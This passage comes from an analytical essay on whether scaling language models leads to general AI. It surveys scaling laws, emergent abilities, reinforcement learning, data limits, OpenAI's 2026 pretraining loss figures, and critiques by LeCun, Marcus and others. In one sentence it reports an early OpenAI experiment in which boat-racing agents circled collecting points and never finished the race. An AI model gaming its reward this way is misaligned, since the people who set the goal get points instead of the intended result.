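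Sutskever and Hinton are right that learning to predict text pushes a model to represent what the text is about, but only as far as this helps it predict the training examples. Predicting the culprit's name in a detective novel is an extreme case. Most tokens depend on grammar and common knowledge, so a model can get much better at prediction on average without being able to identify the culprit.

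### Scaling laws

A scaling law predicts a model's loss before anyone trains it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted this formula to the results:

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

$L$ is the loss per token in natural logarithms, $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The team's constants were $E=1.69$, $A=406.4$, $B=410.7$, $a=0.34$ and $b=0.28$. $E$ is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because people's next words are partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the added loss from having too few weights and too little data.

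Chinchilla, which came out of this work, has 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 1.690 + 0.084 + 0.163 = 1.937. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many weights but trained on only 300 billion tokens, which gives 1.690 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993. Both training runs used similar amounts of computing power, so the formula implies that DeepMind had made Gopher too big and trained it on too little data. Chinchilla did perform better, scoring 67.5% on a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60%.

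The returns diminish steeply. Training a model with ten times Chinchilla's weights on ten times its data would take about a hundred times the computing power, and the predicted loss would only fall from 1.937 to 1.814. The importance of this drop depends on what a model can do at 1.814 that it can't do at 1.937, which the formula doesn't predict.

The original fit also had a mistake. For *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI recovered the data points from a published graph and found that the formula matched them poorly. Their fit has $E=1.82$, $A=482$, $B=2085$, $a=0.35$ and $b=0.37$. It keeps the same general shape but raises the floor, which leaves Chinchilla with about 0.16 of removable loss instead of 0.25. The estimate of how much is left to gain changed a lot, even though both fits rely on the same set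 of experiments.

Sarma and colleagues still count scaling laws among the few inputs to AI forecasting that have real predictive value. That seems fair when the training recipe is fixed. But when developers change the recipe, the constants in the scaling law also change, so the law is a poor guide to what a new method will achieve.

### From lower loss to new abilities

GPT-3 was much better at arithmetic than the next-largest model in its series. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. If they are right, abilities appear abruptly even though loss falls smoothly, so a developer can forecast a model's loss without knowing what the model will be able to do.

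Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps often come from the scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability $p$. If only a perfect answer counts, the score is $p^{10}$. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. The model has improved steadily but seems to acquire the skill suddenly. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of the apparent jumps appeared under two scoring rules, one of which accepts only an exact match. The researchers also deliberately produced "emergent" abilities in image models by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

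This is a good argument against treating the jumps as mysterious, but a weaker one for ignoring them, because people often need the whole answer to be correct, as they do with a proof. Both sides agree that models with lower loss can do more. They disagree about whether anyone can predict what those models will be able to do.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested the link between loss and ability more directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models of different sizes and found that those with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, and this threshold remained when the researchers used gentler scoring.

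OpenAI has seen something similar at a larger scale. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports the company's statement that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). His complaint is fair, and it counts against confidence on either side, because nobody can tell from a loss curve whether a missing ability will appear.

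### What reinforcement learning adds

Pachocki recalls that in mid-2023 a project called RLSlow gave OpenAI its first convincing evidence that it could scale up the training of reasoning models. By this account, the training unlocked pretrained models' ability to form their own chains of thought. It is disputed whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve problems it could not solve before or only makes it use its existing abilities more reliably.

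Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for the modest reading in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models up to a few hundred attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. With one attempt, models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the base models (the same models straight after pretraining). As the number of attempts grew, the base models overtook them in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning.

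A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. In 256 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. If reinforcement learning then raises its success rate to 60% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 2% to 30%, but it can now solve only one of the two problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had made good solutions more frequent without adding new ones, and had narrowed what the model would try.

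Two replies appeared within months. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen, Liu and colleagues pointed out that a base model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. When they counted only attempts with both sound reasoning and a correct answer, the trained models stayed ahead. Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia argued that earlier training runs had been too short and too narrow. For *ProRL* (2025), they trained a small model for much longer on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the base model never solved, however often it tried. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest.

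The dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or draws out existing ones matters less than it seemed to in 2025. A base model gives every possible string of tokens some probability, including a correct proof of an open conjecture, so in a trivial sense reinforcement learning never adds anything. But if the probability of that proof is one in a trillion, the distinction makes no practical difference to anyone who wants the proof.

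The size of the effect is easier to establish. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in the post *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, gives two of its comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the reasoning model o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3.

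In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the same thing across 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. He‌ measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Among models with equal pretraining loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year. Scores for the best open models as a group rose 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (between 35% and 75%) did not come from better prediction. Some of this will be due to other changes after pretraining, such as letting models reason for longer. Ivanov also doubts whether the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models.

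It is less clear how widely reinforcement learning helps. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three measures at about the time reasoning models arrived, but not on a fourth, which is built from a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML. Models get only five attempts at those tasks and no outside tools, a set-up that recent training has not focused on. Pachocki concedes that current algorithms improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than ones that are hard to quantify. Both observations weaken the case for general capability, because they fit a method that makes models much better at tasks developers can score but helps less with other tasks.

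### Whether the text will run out

Sutskever himself has raised one of the best-known objections to the view. At a machine-learning conference in December 2024, he said that pretraining in its familiar form would end, because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet to train on. In the scaling formula, $D$ stops rising, and past some point adding weights helps little.

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that the stock of usable public text written by people is about 300 trillion tokens, and they expected developers to have used all of it by some time between 2026 and 2032. That is about 200 times as much text as Chinchilla was trained on. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, limited data would then add 0.04 to the loss, compared with 0.16 for Chinchilla. Developers can also use a text more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues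 found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that up to four passes over the same data worked almost as well as fresh data, with falling returns after that.

The more ambitious reply is to use synthetic data, text that models generate to train other models. This can fail badly. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained each generation of a model on the output of the one before. Rare material disappeared first, and eventually the text degenerated. But they discarded most or all of the human text at every round, which a sensible developer would not do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues kept the original data and added the synthetic data to it, and the models did not collapse.

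The best evidence that models can learn something new from model-written text, and not just avoid collapse, comes from cases where something filters the output. Microsoft's phi-4 learned largely from synthetic text, much of it written by GPT-4o, yet it beat GPT-4o at graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics, according to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Aneja and colleagues, 2024). Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks also produces filtered data. The model makes thousands of attempts, a checker discards the bad ones, and the rest contain information that was in nobody's text. This works only where there is a checker, so data remains scarce in fields where judging an answer is as hard as giving one.

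### Pretraining loss in 2026

For years, outsiders had to guess whether pretraining was still improving at the leading companies. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published its own pretraining record. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes most of modern AI as methods for harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large dataset, and proposes that companies use the loss as a shared measure of progress.

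Small improvements in prediction have gone with large changes in what language models can do. OpenAI measured the loss on a held-out part of its own code, so its figures are not comparable with Chinchilla's. overfeed.news lists GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms per token, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right next token a probability of 37%, GPT-4 40%, and the model that started producing new mathematics 47%. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, which would be a probability of about 50%.

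Pretraining loss fell slowly until early 2026 and much faster afterwards. Mowshowitz notes that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between those models came from later stages of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of released models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown.

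Pretraining was not finished, at least at OpenAI, despite claims that it was. Raschka argued in 2025 that it was merely boring compared with reinforcement learning, and the evidence now favours his view. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, since newer models train on more code and OpenAI tested them on code. In Ivanov's open models, though, the losses on code and on web text rose and fell closely together. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort comparisons with the oldest models. But that change happened in 2024, too early to explain a bend in 2026.

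gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a cause for the bend that METR's analysis left out. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It fixed the problems around March 2026, so two years of ordinary human research and a stock of unused computing power took effect at once. If so, the steep part of the curve shows OpenAI catching up, and the curve will probably flatten.

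General ability has also not sped up as much as the improvement in loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, covers a METR note about this gap. OpenAI's loss departs from its earlier trend, while two indices of overall capability do not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, that is, longer reasoning. Lower loss does bring wider ability, but a sevenfold speed-up in prediction has not produced a sevenfold speed-up in ability, and nobody has found a stable relationship between the two.

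### AI that does AI research

Language models could also lead to general capability indirectly. Even if critics are right that these models will never do certain things a general system must do, such as learning on the job, the models could still invent a system that does. Pachocki expects something close to this, writing of "a strong expectation" that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly drive their own development. OpenAI has made building an automated AI researcher a priority.

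This version of the argument is hard to refute because failures at particular tasks do not count against it. The relevant evidence is whether AI is speeding up AI research. The recent proofs in mathematics are encouraging, since they show that models can produce ideas that experts had not. But a proof can be checked on an ordinary computer, while a new training method has to be tested in experiments on very large ones. Pachocki observes that progress in algorithms tends to go with access to computing power. If experiments are the bottleneck, even a million AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for computers to run them on.

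The companies' own figures mostly measure activity. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that OpenAI's researchers get 3.1 days of machine work for each day of their own. That doesn't make research 3.1 times faster, because some of it will be work that nobody would otherwise have done. The share of tasks that agents complete alone is more informative. For two-to-four-hour tasks at OpenAI, that share rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026, according to 虎嗅's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), a Chinese news analysis. This is fast improvement, but agents still failed at more than half of such tasks. Naam (2026) emphasizes these failures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculating that the tasks agents reliably finish inside OpenAI and Google are more than 30 times shorter than extrapolations from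 benchmarks imply.

The most direct evidence for a speed-up comes from Anthropic, which let METR study its research. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's models have recently improved about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase.

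The pseudonymous commentator nostalgebraist (2024) has a good objection to that last part in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun that year and still updated. OpenAI's models also doubled their rate of progress, but in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and agents were too weak to have contributed. Anthropic's doubling, in late 2025, could be the same one-off gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later. This can't explain all of the 2026 speedup, because OpenAI's pretraining loss, which is measured before any reinforcement learning, also improved faster. For that improvement, the main alternative explanation to AI assistance is gw's backlog of human research.

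## The case that something else is needed

People who doubt that further training of language models will be enough disagree about what to do instead. Some, including LeCun, think language models are the wrong foundation and want to start again from a different design. LeCun advises anyone interested in human-level AI not to work on language models. Others, including Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, think language models are a sound part of a larger system whose other parts are still missing. Hassabis's company builds language models, and he thinks it may need one or two more big ideas.

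### LeCun on the limits of text

LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, compares the data that reaches a language model with the data that reaches a small child. A typical model trains on 30 trillion tokens of about 3 bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and has 2 million optic nerve fibres that each carry about one byte a second:

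$$2\times10^{6}\times16{,}000\times3{,}600\approx1.15\times10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

So the child has taken in slightly more data through the eyes than the model has read, although a person would need 400,000 years to read that much text.

In 2024, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun estimated that the child received 10¹⁵ bytes and the model 2 × 10¹³, a ratio of fifty to one. The ratio has since fallen to about 1.2, because developers have used more text and LeCun has cut his estimate of what the optic nerve carries by a factor of ten. Bytes are also a poor measure of what a learner can get from data. An hour of staring at a wall delivers 7 billion bytes, as much as several thousand books, and children born blind learn to talk and reason without any visual data.

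The argument is stronger as a point about the kind of data. People rarely write down what everybody already knows, such as what happens when someone tilts a full cup. LeCun often cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that things easy for people are hard for machines and vice versa. A 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, according to Transformer.

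LeCun also has an explanation for why prediction worked so well on text. "Language is easy", he said in Davos in January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). A vocabulary is finite, so a model can give every possible next token a probability. He says in an interview that nobody knows how to do this for every possible next frame of a video (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). A model that averages several possible futures produces a blur. That was true of early video models, but today's generators make sharp, photorealistic video. They still have trouble with physics, which is closer to what LeCun most wants a system to learn.

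### Errors that add up

LeCun's best-known argument is about how language models write. In LeCun (2023), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at MIT, $e$ is the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
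|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

LeCun concluded that the models were "doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix the problem. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reported that he later repeated the argument at New York University.

The algebra is correct, but *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) identifies three assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent of each other, and no later token can repair a wrong one. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) notes that LeCun himself has called independence a strong assumption.

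The third assumption affects the result most. Suppose a model on track has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, and a model that has gone wrong has a 10% chance at each step of getting back on track. In the long run, it is on track 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.01) = 91% of the time. LeCun's formula gives it practically no chance of being on track after 1,000 steps. Models do recover in this way. A commenter in *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, an online debate, noted that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong answer, revise it and finish with the right one.

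Tokens also differ in how much depends on them. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text really depend on distant context. If only those tokens can ruin a 1,000-token answer, an error rate of 1% on each gives a 40% chance of success, compared with 0.004% if every token could ruin it. The chance of success still decays exponentially with length, but more slowly. To avoid exponential decay, a model would need the number of crucial tokens to grow more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that it does, but they admit that nobody has measured all the quantities in their model on a single test.

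Some evidence supports LeCun. A model may make more mistakes when the text so far contains its own earlier ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning and estimates that something like it occurred in 20% of agents' failures on GAIA, a test of general assistant work, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% in a simulated household. Errors that cause further errors are worse than independent ones. How far they spread depends on the task, according to a mathematical analysis in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026). In code, most lines depend on a few others nearby, so damage tends to stay local, whereas one early mistake in a poem can spoil the whole.

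Developers can also put error correction around the model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed a puzzle of more than a million steps without a mistake. It split the puzzle into the smallest possible steps, had the model answer each one several times, took a vote, and threw out suspicious answers. If each answer is wrong 1% of the time and errors are independent, a majority vote of eleven answers is wrong about once in two billion steps. But the designers could split this puzzle into tiny, similar steps in advance, which few jobs allow.

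One participant in *Contra LeCun* made the argument without the formula. A model's writing differs slightly from human writing, so the more it writes, the further it gets from anything in its training data, and it has no examples of how to continue well from there. This was a serious worry about models that only imitate text. Reinforcement learning eases it, because the model then trains on its own attempts, including those that went wrong. Agents now often finish day-long jobs that run to far more than 10,000 tokens. LeCun's formula therefore doesn't hold for language models in general, but it is still a good warning about long tasks where nothing reveals a mistake.

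### How JEPA works

LeCun wants to replace token prediction with a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts an abstract summary of what will happen and leaves out the details. In the interview with Manyika, he compares this to the ideal gas law, which predicts a gas's pressure from its temperature and volume without needing the position of each molecule.

The easiest version to follow is a small one that LeCun helped develop. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trained it on recordings of simulated robots and their actions.

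1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns each video frame into a short list of numbers, $z_t$.
2. A predictor, a second network, takes $z_t$ and the robot's action $a_t$, and guesses the list for the next frame, $\hat z_{t+1}$.
3. The encoder processes the real next frame to get $z_{t+1}$. Training adjusts both networks to bring the guess closer to it.
4. To plan, the system encodes the present scene and a picture of the goal. It tries out many random sequences of actions in the predictor and keeps those that end nearest the goal. It then tries variations on these and repeats the process.
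5. The robot performs the first few actions of the best plan, looks again and makes a new plan.

Step 3 has a trap known as collapse. If the encoder gives every frame the same list, the predictor is always right and the system has learned nothing. Maes and colleagues prevent this with a second term in the training penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert\hat z_{t+1}-z_{t+1}\rVert^2+\lambda\,\text{SIGReg}(Z)$$

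The first term is the squared distance between the predicted and actual values. The second measures how a batch of lists, $Z$, is spread along 1,024 random directions and penalises any direction in which the spread isn't a bell curve. Identical lists have no spread, so they get a high penalty. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The model has only 15 million weights and trains in a few hours on a single graphics chip.

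*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) applied a related method at a much larger scale. The model was trained on more than a million hours of video with patches hidden, and learned to predict the encoder's summary of the hidden parts. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot video, it could plan movements for robot arms to pick up objects and put them down in two laboratories from which it had no training data.

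*Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) describes LeCun's longer-term plan to stack such models. For a trip from New York to Paris, the top level would plan to get to the airport and catch a flight, and lower levels would plan how to reach the street and find a taxi. In his lecture, LeCun contrasts this with language-model agents, which he says go straight from a situation to an action without predicting the result.

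Errors also compound in JEPA. Maes and colleagues write that their model's prediction errors accumulate as plans get longer, which is why the robot stops to look again after a few actions. Developers of language-model agents take a similar approach by having an agent run a program and read the result before continuing. LeCun concedes to Manyika that some systems search by having a language model propose many answers and a second network choose among them, but he says these are no longer pure language models. Excluding them makes his claim about planning easier to defend but less relevant to the systems companies now build.

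His examples have changed too. In the 2023 lecture he listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and tool use as things these models were not good for. By April 2026 he was asking why AI can win at the mathematical olympiad and write code but can't clear the dinner table. Language models have improved enough to disprove much of the 2023 list, but their progress has done much less to help AI with physical tasks such as clearing a table.

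### Learning from people or from experience

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, and his former student David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, object that language models learn from text, which teaches them what a person would say next. An agent needs to know what will happen if it acts, and it can only find that out by acting. In a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton argued that human data also limits how far a system can go. A machine trained on the thought of an earlier century would reason with that century's physics and need experiments to get beyond it. AlphaZero surpassed human play without learning from human games.

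Sutton also argued, in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, that general methods that use a lot of computation usually beat attempts to build in human knowledge. Supporters of scaling often cite the essay, but Sutton is less sure that it supports their case, because training on human writing is arguably another way of building in human knowledge.

A system that learns purely from experience can have trouble getting started. A chess program can begin with random moves, because games soon end and it can learn from the results. But random typing will practically never produce a correct proof or a working program, so the learner gets no reward to learn from. Pretraining on human text avoids this problem by making the model's first attempts reasonable. Someone also has to choose the reward, and the system may earn it without doing what was intended. Transformer recalls an early OpenAI experiment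 in which agents in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is a form of learning from experience, so today's models already do part of what Silver and Sutton propose. They still lack a long period of learning in an environment where nobody has prepared the tasks, with weights that keep changing throughout. Silver and Sutton are probably right that a general system needs something like this. That doesn't mean the system must do without human text, which is the part of their idea with the least evidence.

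### Form and meaning

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a more philosophical objection in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as the relation between these forms and what speakers intend to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. They conclude that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning.

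They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands or the objects the messages are about, but it is excellent at spotting patterns. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well, and when A describes a home-made coconut catapult, it gets by with a reply like "great job". Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

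This has been a poor prediction of how models behave. The octopus fails partly because A and B had never discussed bears, whereas people have written a great deal about bears, and present models give sensible advice on them. The Othello network described earlier also worked out the state of a board it was never shown. Bender and Koller's second example was a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub and then asked to give a program's output. They accepted that the code contains tests pairing inputs with outputs, but counted these as partial grounding, meaning a link to something beyond form. By that standard, ordinary web text contains a lot of grounding, and models that process images or run code have more.

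The argument is stronger as a claim about what understanding is. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, notes that some people accept that language models pass the Turing test but still deny that they are intelligent. *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026), from Brown University's robotics laboratory, holds that something profound is missing despite the models' fluency. If meaning requires intentions about the world, correct answers alone can't prove that a text-only model has it. But this version of the argument is little help in predicting which tasks such a model will fail.

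### Marcus on unfamiliar cases

Gary Marcus predicts that language models will do well on inputs similar to their training data and fail on inputs that differ from it, a difference researchers call distribution shift. His argument dates from the 1990s, when he trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers and showed them only even ones, which all end in 0. Given an odd number, the networks got the last digit wrong. A person would have picked up the rule "copy every digit", but the networks had learned only what was true of their examples. Marcus thinks language models have the same weakness on a vastly larger scale. In his view, more training data widens the range of inputs they can handle but doesn't stop them from failing outside it.

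Marcus's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, cites a 2025 Apple study in which reasoning models failed at larger versions of familiar puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ discs takes $2^n-1$ moves, so ten discs need 1,023. A simple rule solves the puzzle at every size, so someone who knows the rule should be able to solve larger versions too.

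The million-step puzzle in the voting experiment was also the Tower of Hanoi. The experiment shows that language models can carry out very large versions of the puzzle, but people designed the decomposition and the voting, so Marcus can fairly say that the model did not do it alone. Adam Brown of Google DeepMind gave a different reply in a debate with LeCun, pointing out that models solve olympiad problems that were not in their training data, as The Decoder reported. The proofs of open conjectures since then are stronger evidence, because no training text contained them. Marcus's main concern is that models are unreliable on unfamiliar problems, and the proofs do not show that this weakness is gone.

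Marcus told an audience in late 2025 that language models are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI, according to Axios (*Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*). A model that reliably solved rule-based problems of any size without outside tools would be strong evidence against his view.

### The argument that general intelligence is impossible to model

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make the most sweeping claim, that no machine will ever have general intelligence. They accept that the mind is entirely physical, but argue that computers run mathematical models, and that mathematics can only partly model complex systems like the one that produces human intelligence.

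Landgrebe and Smith's formal argument rests on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over many parallel ones. They give the example of a non-ergodic gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average across players grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05, but a single player's money typically shrinks by 5% a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95. After 100 rounds, players who started with $100 have about $13,000 on average, while a typical player has about 50 cents. Landgrebe and Smith say that human behaviour and its surroundings are much more deeply non-ergodic, in that the future is not drawn from the same distribution as the past, so good performance on past data does not guarantee good performance in future.

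They answer two theoretical objections. The first is that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function. They reply that this theorem covers fixed functions on a bounded domain and does not guarantee that training will find the right weights. The second is that a computer could in principle simulate the physics of a brain. They reply that this is a conjecture, and that a simulation would need the initial state of about 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can measure.

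These replies to the objections are reasonable, but they don't establish the conclusion. General capability doesn't require a guarantee, since people don't have one either. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation. If one physical system can do this, they need to explain why an artificial one could not. The difficulty of simulating a brain doesn't explain it, because aircraft designers didn't have to simulate a bird, and evolution produced brains without a mathematical model.

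Landgrebe and Smith also argue that test scores are weak evidence. OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some of those flaws made the test reject correct solutions, which made models look worse than they were. But the audit also found that models could reproduce some of the answers from memory, which does support Landgrebe and Smith's argument. They concede that bad tests don't prove impossibility. Their most testable prediction is that models won't cope with sequences of tokens absent from their training material. A new proof is such a sequence, so this prediction has already failed in mathematics.

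### Language models as one part of a system

The second group of critics disputes less of what language models have achieved. In Davos, Hassabis said he thought they lacked the ability to learn from a few examples, continual learning, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. Transformer reports that he has put the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing at about 50%. That leaves about a 50% chance that existing techniques, with some innovation, will be enough, so he is as close to the scaling view as to its critics.

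Sutskever, whose ideas did much to inspire the scaling view, said in a November 2025 interview that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research, 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling, and the field is now back in an age of research, "just with big computers". He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and becomes the best, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. He expected the second to have the better career, and thought that current models resemble the first. The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 suggests that he called the end of the scaling age too early, but it does not show that models have begun to generalise like the second student. OpenAI has itself hired Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, to study new designs.

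Thore Graepel, one of AlphaGo's creators, thinks the missing part is search, according to Sina Tech's *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026), a Chinese report on his essay. In AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, its network for imitating human players gave the now-famous move 37 about a one in 10,000 chance of being played. AlphaGo chose the move because a separate search through possible continuations showed that it led to a better position. Graepel says that a language model's chain of thought is only more token prediction, with no separate mechanism to overrule it. He wants a system that keeps an explicit record of what is established, in doubt or ruled out. A language model would propose each step, and an independent judge would accept it only if the evidence supported it.

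David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, objected that people also lack a record of their beliefs that can be inspected, and often invent their reasons afterwards. Graepel answered that people reason well only with paper and the discipline of the scientific method. Duvenaud then asked whether giving language models similar tools would be enough. Graepel's plan is similar to that, so the two may disagree more about what "reasoning" means than about what to build.

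Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules like those in expert systems. In a simple case, a language model translates a question into logical statements, a program derives what follows from them, and the model puts the result back into words. The program cannot make a logical error, but the model can still mistranslate the question. Marcus has long called for such hybrids. LeCun agrees with him about language models but not about hybrids, and thinks symbols can emerge inside a neural network.

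Yuan Cao, who left DeepMind to co-found Unreasonable Labs, compares a language model to a net that always has small holes, however densely woven. His company adds a symbolic procedure that is meant to form new concepts. The company says its system designed a strong, light and flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. When Transformer's writer and editor gave the same problem to an ordinary language model, Claude Opus 4.8, it produced something similar, so the example is weak evidence that the symbolic procedure was necessary. Better evidence for hybrids comes from mathematics, where language models work with proof checkers, which are symbolic programs. Some people describe that work as a success for neurosymbolic AI, and others as a success for language models.

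Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, treats the language model as a store of patterns and proposes four levels of control above it. The first supplies context that draws out the right patterns. The second checks whether the reasoning supports the answer. The third records commitments and can undo them, and the fourth manages debate among several models and determines when to answer or refuse. Chang shows that context can strongly steer a model: every leading model he tested answered 11 to "8 − 3" after seeing two sums that used the minus sign for addition.

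In one of Chang's tests, GPT-5.1 followed misleading hints on mathematics problems 11.4% of the time, sometimes after working out the correct answer. Adding a coordination layer reduced this to zero, but the system also rejected 12% of correct hints. Leading models scored at least 96% on questions about what the data show but only 20% to 75% on questions about what would have happened otherwise. Chang predicts that no model will narrow that gap to within 10 points through scaling or reinforcement learning alone. The prediction is risky because developers can train a model to check its own answers. A coordination layer also resembles the harness that already surrounds every agent, so in practice companies have partly adopted Chang's view while continuing to scale.

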